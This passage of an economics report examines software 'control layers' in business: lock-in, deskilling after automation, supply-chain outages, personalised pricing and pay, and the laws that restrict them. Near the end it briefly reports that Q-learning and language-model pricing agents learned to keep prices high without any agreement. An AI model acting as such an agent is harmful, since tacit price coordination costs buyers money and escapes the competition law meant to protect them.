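One reply is that lock-in to an inferior system is hard to prove even where it exists, because nobody can observe how the losing system would have developed. Researchers therefore disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, a question Lewin takes up in a mostly favorable review of Liebowitz and Margolis's book. According to *Path dependence*, Vergne and Durand have tried to specify the conditions under which the theory can be tested.

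A stronger reply is that the objection concerns efficiency for the firms that choose the system and leaves out people who have no say in the choice. Even if the objection is right, leaving can be expensive. A software company has good reason to pay landlords to switch to a program that earns them more, but little reason to pay them to adopt one that lowers rents. A control layer can therefore be hard to remove, and bad for tenants, even when the landlords make no mistake.

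### The ironies of automation

Unlike the other sources of lock-in, a loss of skills may go unnoticed until the firm needs them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem among operators of industrial plants. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. The two operators differ largely in gain and timing, which also determined whether the strawberry price settled. These skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched a machine for years may now be an inexperienced one.

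Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge thought they might then need more skill than usual, as the passages in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic don't you think* (2018) show. Designers also automate whatever is easy to automate, which leaves people with an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. Colyer's *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes her final irony, that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because people so rarely have to intervene.

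A buyer who takes over strawberry orders after five years of watching software place them could easily forget to count the boxes already on the truck, as players of the Beer Game often did with their own incoming orders.

### How much skill do people lose?

An accounting firm that removed an automation system discovered by accident that its accountants could no longer do the underlying work properly, according to Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI*. The case is similar to the grocer's, but one case cannot show how common the problem is.

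Experiments give clearer evidence of cause, but over much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems, with GPT-5 available to a randomly chosen group. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The group that had been given GPT-5 solved 57%, compared with 74% for the others. Participant screening may have exaggerated that gap. In a larger repeat with better screening, the figures were 71% and 77%.

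In the repeat study, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, during which the unaided group got more practice. The results are better evidence that AI prevents learning than that it destroys an established skill.

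*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. It also found that people's results with AI led to overestimates of how well they would do without it. A manager who judges buyers by their assisted work could make the same error.

Medicine provides the best evidence on experienced professionals, and the studies disagree. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections, including that the two groups of patients differed and that the number of adenomas found per examination did not decline significantly.

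Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the question more directly in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The odds of finding one were 0.93 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but not a smaller one, though the two studies counted different growths.

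The Norwegian result is reassuring about software that helps people do a job. It is less relevant to the grocer because the doctors kept examining patients throughout, whereas a buyer whose program places every order no longer does any of the ordering.

### Outages as tests of dependence

An outage shows what a company can still do when its software disappears without warning. On 21 November 2024, a ransomware attack hit Blue Yonder, which provides supply chain software to more than 3,000 customers. ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack* puts the number of Starbucks stores affected at around 11,000. Starbucks kept serving customers during the outage. Managers recorded working hours with pen and paper, as Heinzl (2024) reported in *Starbucks is using pens and paper to track pay after vendor hack*. Starbucks could process payroll again within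 five days, according to ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*, and had restored its scheduling system by mid-December.

The same attack did more harm to Morrisons, which used the software to manage its warehouses for fresh food. Timesheet errors are easier to fix than delays to fresh food, which spoils. The supermarket could not see its stock levels for four days, LBC (2025) reports, and product availability had still not fully recovered in late January. Morrisons turned to backup systems and later built a new warehouse system, according to The Grocer's *Morrisons builds new warehouse management system after Blue Yonder cyberattack*.

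United Natural Foods (UNFI), a US distributor that supplies Whole Foods, had a manual fallback that worked but could not handle all its orders. After an intrusion on 5 June 2025, it began processing orders by hand, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) puts lost sales at $350 million to $400 million. Extra labour, spoilage and inefficient workarounds cost another $20 million. By July, deliveries were at or close to their earlier level.

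In October 2026, a larger company was similarly affected. Ahold Delhaize, which owns supermarkets in Europe and the United States, shut down systems after a cyberattack, and several warehouses of its Dutch chain Albert Heijn stopped working. Albert Heijn expected all of them to be working again by 14 October, a few days after the trouble began, with long-life goods returning before fresh food (Nieuws.nl's *Albert Heijn* (2026)). Online ordering was down for eleven days, according to trend.at's *Hacker-Angriff kostet Supermarkt-Riesen Ahold Millionen* (2026). Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales* that the company expects to lose €200 million to €250 million in sales and €75 million to €100 million in operating profit.

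Shoppers had a better fallback than the company did. Hart van Nederland's *Albert Heijn start systemen weer op, concurrenten merken extra drukte* (2026) reports that the rival chains Jumbo, Lidl and Aldi saw more customers and took in extra stock. Topping's *Ahold Delhaize cyber incident disrupts grocery orders across the East Coast* (2026) reports that some of the group's US chains sent shoppers to delivery services such as Instacart. If all the Dutch chains had depended on one supplier, an attack on it could have emptied their shelves at the same time.

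These losses are an imperfect guide to the cost of removing a control layer. A planned removal should cost less because the firm can prepare for it. But during an outage, staff can postpone some work until the system returns, which they could not do after a permanent removal.

### Software in general and AI that decides

None of these attacks shows that a company depends on an AI to make its decisions. Blue Yonder sells AI that forecasts demand, as ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms* notes, but the attack disrupted the computing environment it hosts for customers. Morrisons could no longer track its stock, and a human buyer needs that information as much as a program does. The control loop failed at the sensing step, before the decision step.

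A fairer test would keep the records, scanners and warehouse systems running and switch off only the program that chooses how much to order. The grocer could use the order-up-to formula instead, which cost less than any of the four language-model chains in the typhoon simulations. For routine orders, companies therefore probably depend much less on AI to make decisions than on software in general.

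The layer becomes harder to remove when a firm reduces its staff to match the AI's speed. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes planners who used to need about a week to find out why a demand plan had changed, and who now need minutes with a language model. Without the model, a firm that wanted this analysis every working day would need about five planners. If the firm had let four of them go, it could not remove the model quickly, even though the model only explains the plan.

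An AI that makes decisions is also harder to copy than a formula. The grocer can give another vendor its stock targets, but it may have no written record of what a learning algorithm has learned about its stores. Instructions to an LLM agent are easier to move because they are in ordinary language, but in the pricing experiments, different models behaved very differently under the same instructions. The grocer would therefore have to test the replacement from scratch.

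The asset manager BlackRock runs its own portfolios on a platform called Aladdin and sells access to other investors, including competitors. Aladdin tracks holdings, estimates their risks and handles trades. Clients still choose their investments, so Aladdin is better described as shared infrastructure than as an added control layer, unless its risk estimates reliably determine what they buy and sell. A client that left would have to move years of records and rebuild the daily routines of its trading, risk and accounting staff. An outage or an error in its risk model could affect many investors at once. This danger has led some financial regulators to supervise critical technology suppliers directly.

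### What makes removal practical

Data portability lets a firm take its records to another vendor in a form that another program can read. The grocer's records would include sales, stock targets, past orders and the corrections staff made to them. Regular exports are fairly cheap, although each one creates another copy that could be stolen. The exports cannot include what the vendor learned from other customers, so a new program may still perform worse at first.

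A second supplier costs more because the firm pays for capacity it seldom uses. Suppose an outage has a 5% chance each year of costing the grocer 20 million dollars, and a backup program from a second supplier would halve the loss. The backup is then worth up to 500,000 dollars a year. It is worth much less if both programs run in the same data centre or use the same language model, since one fault could stop both.

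Practicing manual operation preserves the skills that Bainbridge worried about. The grocer could have buyers place the orders for 10 of its 500 stores each day, so each store had a turn every 50 days. If manual orders waste an extra 200 dollars per store, the practice would cost 2,000 dollars a day, or 730,000 a year. The grocer would also learn how much better the program's orders are than the buyers'. Redesigning the software so that staff do more of the thinking might be cheaper. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback made people rely less on an AI assistant for answers, but it remains hard to get them to perform better unaided than people who never had AI.

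Staged withdrawal means switching the program off in a few stores or for a few products at a time. The firm has to run two systems for months, and any harm the old one does continues in the meantime. But a sudden change can also cause harm. If all 500 stores raised their strawberry targets by 10 boxes on the day they returned to manual ordering, suppliers would receive orders for 5,000 extra boxes. Changing 10 stores a day would spread the extra orders over 50 days, at 100 boxes a day.

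Moving in stages works less well when there are network effects. In the market where all 100 firms use system A, a retailer that moves to B ends up better off than before only if at least 97 firms move. A few early movers would lose heavily, so the firms would need to agree to move on the same date, or agree on a way for A's users and B's users to exchange orders.

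## Who gains and who loses

A firm has little reason to stop using a control layer that raises its profit, even if customers or workers lose more than the firm gains. Even a layer that increases the total value a market produces can leave buyers with less. Personalised pricing, which sets each buyer's price using data about that buyer, can have this effect.

### One product, three buyers

Suppose a product costs a shop 2 dollars to supply, and three buyers value it at 10, 7 and 4 dollars. If the shop has to charge everyone the same, it does best at 7, where it sells two and makes a profit of 10. The buyer who values the product at 10 gains 3, and the third buyer goes without. Data about the buyers can change this result in several ways:

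| What the shop knows | Prices offered | Profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 7, 7, 7 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| What each buyer would pay | 10, 7, 4 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Only who would pay just 4 | 7, 7, 4 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Only who would pay 10 | 10, 7, 7 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Perfect personalised pricing raises the total from 13 to 15 dollars because the third buyer now gets the product, but the shop takes the extra 2 dollars and the 3 that buyers had before. With less complete data, the result depends on what the shop learns. It can make an extra sale without leaving anyone worse off if it can identify only the third buyer, but if it can identify only the keenest buyer, it takes 3 dollars from that person without raising the total.

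In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out how the gains from trade can be divided between a seller with no rivals and its buyers. Depending on the seller's data about buyers, almost any division is possible, as long as the seller earns at least as much profit as the best single price would bring and buyers do not lose by buying. In the example, buyers could therefore gain as much as 15 − 10 = 5.

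To see how, suppose there are 12 buyers of each kind, and the shop knows only which of two neighbourhoods each one lives in:

| | Would pay 10 | Would pay 7 | Would pay 4 | Best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| South | 7 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

In the north, prices of 4, 7 and 10 would all earn the shop 40 dollars, so it can charge 4 without earning less. Its total is then 120 dollars, the same as with a single price of 7, but everyone buys and the buyers' total gain rises from 36 dollars to 60. This outcome is possible rather than predicted, because a shop that chooses its own data will look for data that raise its profit.

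### What competition changes

Personalised pricing can benefit buyers when sellers compete. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) starts from a well-known model by Thisse and Vives. In a simple example, two shops stand at opposite ends of a mile-long street, with shoppers spread evenly between them. Shoppers would pay a dollar to avoid walking a mile, and the product costs nothing to supply. If each shop charges every shopper the same price, both charge 1 dollar.

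If the shops know where everyone lives, they compete for each shopper separately. Someone a quarter of a mile from the west shop would walk half a mile further to reach the east shop. The east shop will cut its price to zero to attract her, so the west shop can charge her at most 50 cents. The average price along the street is also 50 cents, and nobody pays more than before.

The benefits are spread less evenly if most shoppers live near the middle of the street. Suppose the number of shoppers rises steadily from zero at each end to a peak halfway along. A small price cut then attracts many customers, so shops that charge everyone the same price charge only 50 cents. Personalised prices bring the average down to 33 cents, but the quarter of shoppers who live closest to a shop pay more than 50 cents.

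Rhodes and Zhou show that buyers as a group can lose even when firms compete, if the product is so expensive to supply that many people go without it. Some buyers will then want only one firm's version at a price that covers its cost, and that firm can charge them as if it had no rivals. Buyers can also do worse when only some firms have data about them than when all or none do. This case may be common, since a large chain with a loyalty programme knows much more about its shoppers than a corner shop.

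### Estimates from real customers

In the best field evidence, personalised prices would help most buyers but leave buyers as a group worse off. Dubé and Misra (2017), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, studied a large digital firm that offered customers randomly chosen prices. They used the responses to train a model of demand and checked its predictions in a second experiment. Compared with the best single price, personalised prices would raise the firm's expected profit by 19% and reduce buyers' total gain by 23%, although over 60% of buyers would pay less.

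The firm had more to gain from a better single price, which alone raised profit by 55%. In *Price Discrimination and Big Data*, Pape, Helmers and colleagues simulated pricing for a mobile puzzle game and found an even larger difference. The best single price would raise the developer's profit by 340%, and perfect personalised pricing would raise it by 347%. Customer data can therefore be very valuable to a firm even if it charges everyone the same price.

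An October 2026 simulation by Durrmeyer, Fournel and Samano, reported in *Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more* (Nordqvist, 2026), uses the 2018 records of 20,748 loyalty-card holders at one US supermarket. In the simulation, personalised prices across 24 product categories raise profit by 7.1% and make 84.1% of shoppers better off, but leave shoppers as a group worse off. For example, if 84 shoppers each saved a dollar and 16 each paid 6 dollars more, shoppers would lose 12 dollars overall. The simulation leaves out competing supermarkets, which might well attract the shoppers facing higher prices.

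### Does the price depend on the time, a test or the person?

All these studies estimate what personalised prices would do. How often shops charge them is harder to establish, because two people can see different prices for other reasons:

| Price varies by | What determines it | Two shoppers at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Demand, stock or costs | See the same price |
| Random test | Chance | May see different prices, whoever they are |
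| Person | Data about the shopper | May see different prices because of who they are |

Surge pricing, for example, varies by time. Personalised pricing can also take the form of discounts, which are harder for outsiders to detect.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) examined documents from six companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, among them grocers, clothing shops and online casinos. Their tools could use a shopper's location, past purchases and mouse movements. Several suppliers claimed their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%.

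The FTC staff illustrated the tools with invented cases, such as a pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) objected to publishing "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". That is a fair criticism of the study as evidence about prices, which the staff said they were still investigating. The documents show that companies sell the tools to many clients, but not how many shoppers pay a personalised price.

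Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports actual prices recorded in tests of Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform. Volunteers filled identical baskets from the same store at the same time. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 supplied usable records, covering five stores. About 74% of the items had more than one price, and for those items the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest. At a Safeway in Seattle, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of the volunteers and $4.89 for 62%.

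Age, race, gender and income did not explain who saw the higher prices. Instacart said it had assigned shoppers to prices at random in tests for ten retailers, and the results were consistent with this. But the sample of 193 could have been too small to detect small differences between groups. Instacart also acknowledged that brands might use behavioural data to target discounts. Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

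Groundwork Collaborative calculated that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. This estimate applies the typical 7% gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets to a year's groceries, so it compares a family that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest. If the totals are assigned at random each week, most families will get a mix of high and low ones.

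Retailers can use the results of random price tests to personalise prices, though the tests themselves are not personalised pricing. Dubé and Misra personalised prices with a model trained on data from randomly set prices. A retailer could also use the same results to choose one better price for all customers.

The evidence on ride-hailing is less clear. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* describes a test in which 174 volunteers checked fares for the same routes at nearly the same time in March and April 2026. The median gap between fares was roughly 50%, according to a letter from Senator Lee's office. The Miami Herald (2026) reports fares of $31, $50, $55 and $65 for one Lyft trip across Kansas City.

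Uber replied in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that these were different trips, priced as market conditions changed, and that it had not personalised the fares. Lyft also denied the findings. In one New York test, three volunteers saw Uber fares below $40 and 17 saw fares around $47. The two clusters look more like a discount for a few riders than a steady change in demand, but they do not show how Uber chose the three. Repeating the test with the same volunteers for several weeks would help, because personalised fares should keep favouring the same people.

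### Do discounts reach poorer buyers?

The best argument for retailers is that data-based discounts reach people who would otherwise go without, like the buyer who could pay only 4 dollars. If poorer shoppers are more sensitive to price, a shop that wants extra sales will offer them the biggest discounts, and richer shoppers will pay more of the shop's costs. In *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* (Novak, 2026), Paul Singer, a lawyer and former consumer protection official, warns that restrictions could also damage loyalty programmes that give shoppers lower prices.

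The studies of the digital firm and the supermarket support part of this argument, since most buyers would gain. Dubé and Misra add that personalised pricing can increase overall welfare if the measure of welfare gives extra weight to equality.

The winners are not necessarily poor. Nordqvist points out that shoppers with similar incomes can differ in how urgently they need something and where else they can buy it. A rich shopper with a car can compare three supermarkets, while a poor one may be able to walk to only one. Software that sets higher prices for customers who will not shop elsewhere could therefore charge the poorer shopper more. The Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) describes another practice, in which a retailer raises everyone's price and then offers discounts to some. The discount may then only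 bring the price back to where it was. Testing the retailers' argument would require data that link the prices people pay to their household incomes.

Some critics would object to personalized pricing even if the poor gained from it. Owens (2026), who leads Groundwork Collaborative, told a US Senate subcommittee that using personal data to charge people different prices for the same item contradicts the principle of fair pricing. This objection is about how the shop chooses the price, so evidence about who pays less cannot settle it.

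### Pay set for each worker

A platform could personalise pay in the same way. Suppose each trip is worth 12 dollars to a ride-hailing company, and three drivers would accept no less than 4, 7 and 10 dollars respectively for one trip each. If the company must offer everyone the same rate, it makes the most by offering 7 dollars. Two drivers accept, the company makes 10 dollars, and the driver who would have worked for 4 dollars gets 3 more than that. If the company knew each driver's minimum, it could pay them 4, 7 and 10 dollars and make 15, and no driver would get more than their minimum.

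The legal scholar Veena Dubal argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that ride-hailing companies already use detailed data to pay people differently for broadly similar work. California drivers she interviewed said they could neither predict nor explain their pay, and some compared the job to gambling. She considers this unfair because drivers can't count on earning more by working harder or longer. Uber denies that it personalises drivers' pay. Interviews are good evidence of how drivers experience the system, but they can't show which data the pay formula uses.

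Unequal hourly earnings do not prove that pay is personalised. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (2021), by Cook, Diamond and colleagues, covered more than a million US Uber drivers who were all paid by the same formula. Men still earned about 7% more an hour, because of differences in experience, location and driving speed.

There is better evidence that the platforms keep a large share of fares. Consumer Reports (2026) puts it at 43% to 49.5% for Uber and Lyft, though the companies pay insurance and other costs from this money. The study of 258 British drivers described earlier found that they earned less after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Drivers as a group can lose in this way even if the algorithm does not use data about individual drivers.

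Algorithms also affect when people work. Shops and restaurants use scheduling software to match staff to expected customers, which lowers wage costs but can leave employees with irregular hours. In *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being*, Schneider and Harknett (2019) surveyed nearly 28,000 hourly workers in US shops and restaurants. Workers with unstable schedules reported more distress and worse sleep, and these problems were more strongly linked to unstable schedules than to low wages. A survey cannot rule out other causes, such as employers with unstable schedules also treating workers worse in other ways.

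Steadier hours need not cost the employer money. Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues found in a randomised experiment in 28 Gap clothing stores, described in *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2022), that more stable and predictable schedules raised productivity by about 5%. A scheduling program that only minimises hours would miss this gain, so in this case a different objective could benefit both workers and the employer.

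Ride-hailing drivers choose their own hours, and many value that highly. Using Uber's data, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues estimate in *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019) that drivers gain more than twice as much from the work as they would under a less flexible arrangement. They do not compare Uber with a platform that offers the same freedom and gives drivers a larger share of the fare.

### Which firms keep the profit?

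A control layer can also shift profit from the firms that use it to the firm that supplies it. In the two-shop strawberry market, each shop paid 2 dollars a crate, charged 5.33 and made 22.2 dollars a day in profit. Suppose one vendor offers software that cuts the cost to 1 dollar a crate by reducing waste. If both shops adopt it, competition lowers the price to 4.67.

| | No software | Both use it, no fee | Both pay 6.4 a day |
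|---|---|---|---|
| Price per crate | 5.33 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Each shop's profit | 22.2 | 26.9 | 20.5 |
| Vendor's income | 0 | 0 | 12.8 |

The vendor can charge each shop about 6.4 dollars a day because a shop that refuses while its rival adopts would make slightly less than 20.5 dollars a day. Each shop is better off paying, whatever the other does, but both end up with less profit than before the software existed. Buyers and the vendor share the gain. If several vendors offered equally good software, competition would lower the fee towards the cost of providing the software, and the shops would keep more.

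There is little field evidence on how software suppliers and their clients divide the gains. The rent study described earlier estimated what coordination cost tenants, but not how RealPage and the landlords split the money. The revenue gains that suppliers reported to the FTC are claims about their clients' sales, made partly in marketing material.

### From profit to political power

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that control of AI could concentrate political power as well as profit. The argument has four steps:

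1. Advanced AI remains expensive and depends on private knowledge, so only a few companies can supply it.
2. Governments want growth and fear falling behind other countries, so they give these companies special legal treatment.
3. The companies use their advantage to take over much of the economy, including energy and logistics.
4. They can then put pressure on a country or a rival firm by cutting off software it depends on.

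Carvalho compares such a cut-off to a national strike. He presents the scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely harmful outcome, rather than a finding. He accepts that it depends on how cheaply other companies can catch up with the leading models. If they can do so easily, customers can change supplier and the threat in the last step is much weaker.

The threat is also weaker against customers that are not locked in. Backup suppliers and practice at manual operation therefore have political value, which a firm will probably ignore when deciding whether to pay for them.

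Carvalho also argues that elites have supported public education and welfare partly because they needed workers and soldiers. If machines replaced both, elites would have less reason to keep funding these programs. This resembles the gradual disempowerment argument described earlier, but the danger here comes from the people who own the AI. In his view, it matters "who controls those who control the AI".

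The model by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raises a political problem even if nobody abuses their power. Hayek's argument about local knowledge gave societies an economic reason to spread decisions among many owners, which also spread power. If AI makes that knowledge easy to move, central ownership may produce more. Suppose a chain would produce 110 under central ownership and 100 under local owners. A society would then need a political reason to keep the local owners, because keeping them would reduce output by 10.

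As described earlier, the largest US retailers' share of sales has grown, which is the direction the model predicts, but share of sales does not measure profit or political influence.

Firms that use pricing software have influenced legislation to restrict it. In Colorado, the sponsors of a bill against personalised prices and wages asked a committee not to advance it after what Groundwork Collaborative calls "significant industry pushback". But Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have recently restricted the use of shoppers' personal data in pricing, according to CT Mirror's *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026).

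## How law can limit, inspect or switch off the layer

Lawmakers can regulate a control layer at several points in its loop. They can restrict the data a program uses, the way it sets a price, or how far it may act before something stops it. They can also require a firm to tell people about the program or to have a person review its decisions. The newest American laws restrict the data a program uses.

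### Personal data in prices

Maryland bars food retailers and delivery services from dynamic pricing. Connecticut has a similar ban and also makes firms disclose personalised pricing, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Both states acted before June 2026. Maryland's law covers both prices that change in real time and prices based on personal data, CBS News' *New Maryland law aims to prevent instant grocery price changes in stores* reports.

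On 23 July 2026, New Jersey's governor signed a ban on surveillance pricing, according to ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026). The ban applies to data that shops collect online and through cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) describes it as a grocery law, but other reports don't mention that limit.

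New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the One Fair Price Act, on 4 June 2026, according to EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). The bill would bar businesses from using data such as a shopper's purchase history, location or income to generate an individual price. Prices could still vary with demand or stock, and coupons, loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as veterans would remain legal. Penalties would be up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, or the profit from the violation if greater.

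Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to decide whether to sign the bill, and a business group was still urging a veto on 1 December, according to Bolt (2026), in *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*. She could also sign it in return for changes. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reports that Hochul approved at least five other bills in November after lawmakers agreed to amend them next year.

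Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that Seattle's ban on surveillance pricing became law in October, and that New York City's council voted 44–5 on 12 November for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation.

### Would a ban end discounts?

The Business Council of New York State argues that the state bill would stop companies from offering some customers discounts based on their data. The state attorney general, whose office helped write the bill, disputes this, according to Clark (2026) in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*.

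The earlier example of one product and three buyers shows why the wording matters. The product costs the shop 2 dollars, and the buyers value it at 10, 7 and 4 dollars. Suppose the shop has enough data to know this:

| What the law allows | Prices | Shop's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | 7, 7, 7 | 10 | 3 |
| A personal discount, but no price above 7 | 7, 7, 4 | 12 | 3 |
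| Any list price and any personal discount | 10, 7, 4 | 15 | 0 |

A strict ban on personal prices leaves the third buyer without the product. But if the law allowed every personal discount, the shop could get around the ban by setting a list price of 10 and calling the other two prices discounts. An exception for discounts is safer if any shopper can read the terms and try to meet them, as with a student discount. It would still rule out some useful offers, because the shop could not afford to let all three buyers claim a coupon meant only for the third.

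At a Senate hearing in August 2026, the marketing professor Z. John Zhang said personalised prices could help people who would otherwise be priced out (Nordqvist, 2026, *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions*). That is true of the third buyer, but the estimates from real customers described earlier suggest that buyers as a group would lose from personalised pricing. A ban therefore helps some shoppers and hurts others, who may outnumber those it helps.

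Enforcing a law may be harder than drafting it. Suppose a shop gains $3 by overcharging one shopper. A $1,000 fine outweighs that gain on average if the chance of getting caught is above 0.3%. But each shopper sees only one price, so an inspector has to compare many shoppers' prices or examine the program. New York's lawmakers removed a clause that would have let individuals sue, which would leave the attorney general to find violations.

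### Federal action

Congress has not passed a law on personalised pricing, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. On 19 August 2026 it proposed a policy for applying that power to personalised pricing. According to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), a firm may be breaking the law if it sets a price using shoppers' data without clearly disclosing this, when shoppers reasonably expect that the price does not depend on their data. This approach permits personalised prices if firms give proper notice. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the agency should also limit how businesses use the data.

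On 28 October the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to explain their pricing. Some must also explain how they set workers' pay. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that each company has 45 days to answer, so the replies are due around mid-December. The inquiry is a study and involves no accusations, but it could supply the evidence that the agency's 2025 report lacked. It also marks a change from early 2025, when the FTC's new chairman closed a public consultation on the subject more than two months early, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*.

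Older consumer law already covers some cases. Smalley notes that Target, a US retailer, paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors, who alleged that customers saw lower prices in the parking lot than inside the store.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Two shops that charge everyone the same high price are a matter for competition law, since a ban on using personal data would not affect that price. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination... or conspiracy" that restrains trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Neither normally applies when firms watch each other's prices and decide separately not to undercut them. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour, without facts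 suggesting an agreement, is not enough to take a case past its opening stage.

The legal scholar Donald Turner explained the difficulty in 1962 by asking what a court could order the firms to do. In the two-shop strawberry market, a court could not sensibly tell each shop to ignore the other's price. If it told both to charge 5.33 dollars instead of 7, it would become a price regulator and have to recalculate the figure whenever costs changed.

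Competition law still applies to sellers who agree to fix prices and use software to do it. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to carry out the plan. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the 2016 *Eturas* case, which concerned a Lithuanian booking system that had told travel agencies it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The court held that agencies that knew of the message and did not object could be presumed to have colluded. There is no such message when pricing agents learn separately to keep prices high.

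Firms that buy the same program may also escape liability. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels' licences for one company's pricing software did not themselves restrain competition between the hotels. The customers who sued had by then dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another.

### California's law on common pricing algorithms

California amended its competition law with AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026. The statute defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more persons, that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also bans coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommendation, even without an agreement among competitors. Lawsuits under the state's competition law are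 now easier to begin, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

The definition covers both private and public data, so a vendor can't escape it by replacing landlords' private records with advertised rents. Critics say the RealPage judgment leaves that gap open. But the statute does not ban every shared program. A landlord who freely accepts a program's advice, without any agreement, has probably done nothing illegal. Courts will also have to decide what counts as coercion. Threatening to cut off a client that refuses a price probably does, but it is less clear whether making refusals slow and tiresome does.

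The new rules don't cover two shops that use separate programs. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning the kinds of pricing algorithm that sustain high prices, whether or not anyone agreed to use them. Inspectors could test for such algorithms more directly than they can examine a manager's intentions, by running the program, showing it a price cut by a rival and seeing whether it retaliates. This test would have caught the Q-learning programs described earlier but missed many of the language models in Lee's experiment, which kept prices high even though they usually ignored undercutting. Inspectors would also have to check whether a program looks for profitable price cuts of its own.

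### Notices to buyers

New York has required a notice about personalised prices since 10 November 2025. It must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", and the penalty for leaving it out is up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, argued that the requirement violated the constitutional right to free speech, which also limits what a government can force a business to say. A federal court in New York rejected the challenge, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). The judge treated the notice as a plain statement of fact, which a state may require more easily than an opinion. EU consumer law has imposed a similar duty on online and other distance sales since May 2022.

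New York's notice is short enough to avoid the common complaint that disclosures are unreadable, but it tells shoppers very little. If the shop charged its three buyers 10, 7 and 4 dollars, all three would see the same sentence, and the one paying 10 would not know that anyone paid less. Showing the lowest price other shoppers paid that day would be more useful. Shoppers may also come to ignore a notice that appears beside nearly every price, as they have with many cookie banners.

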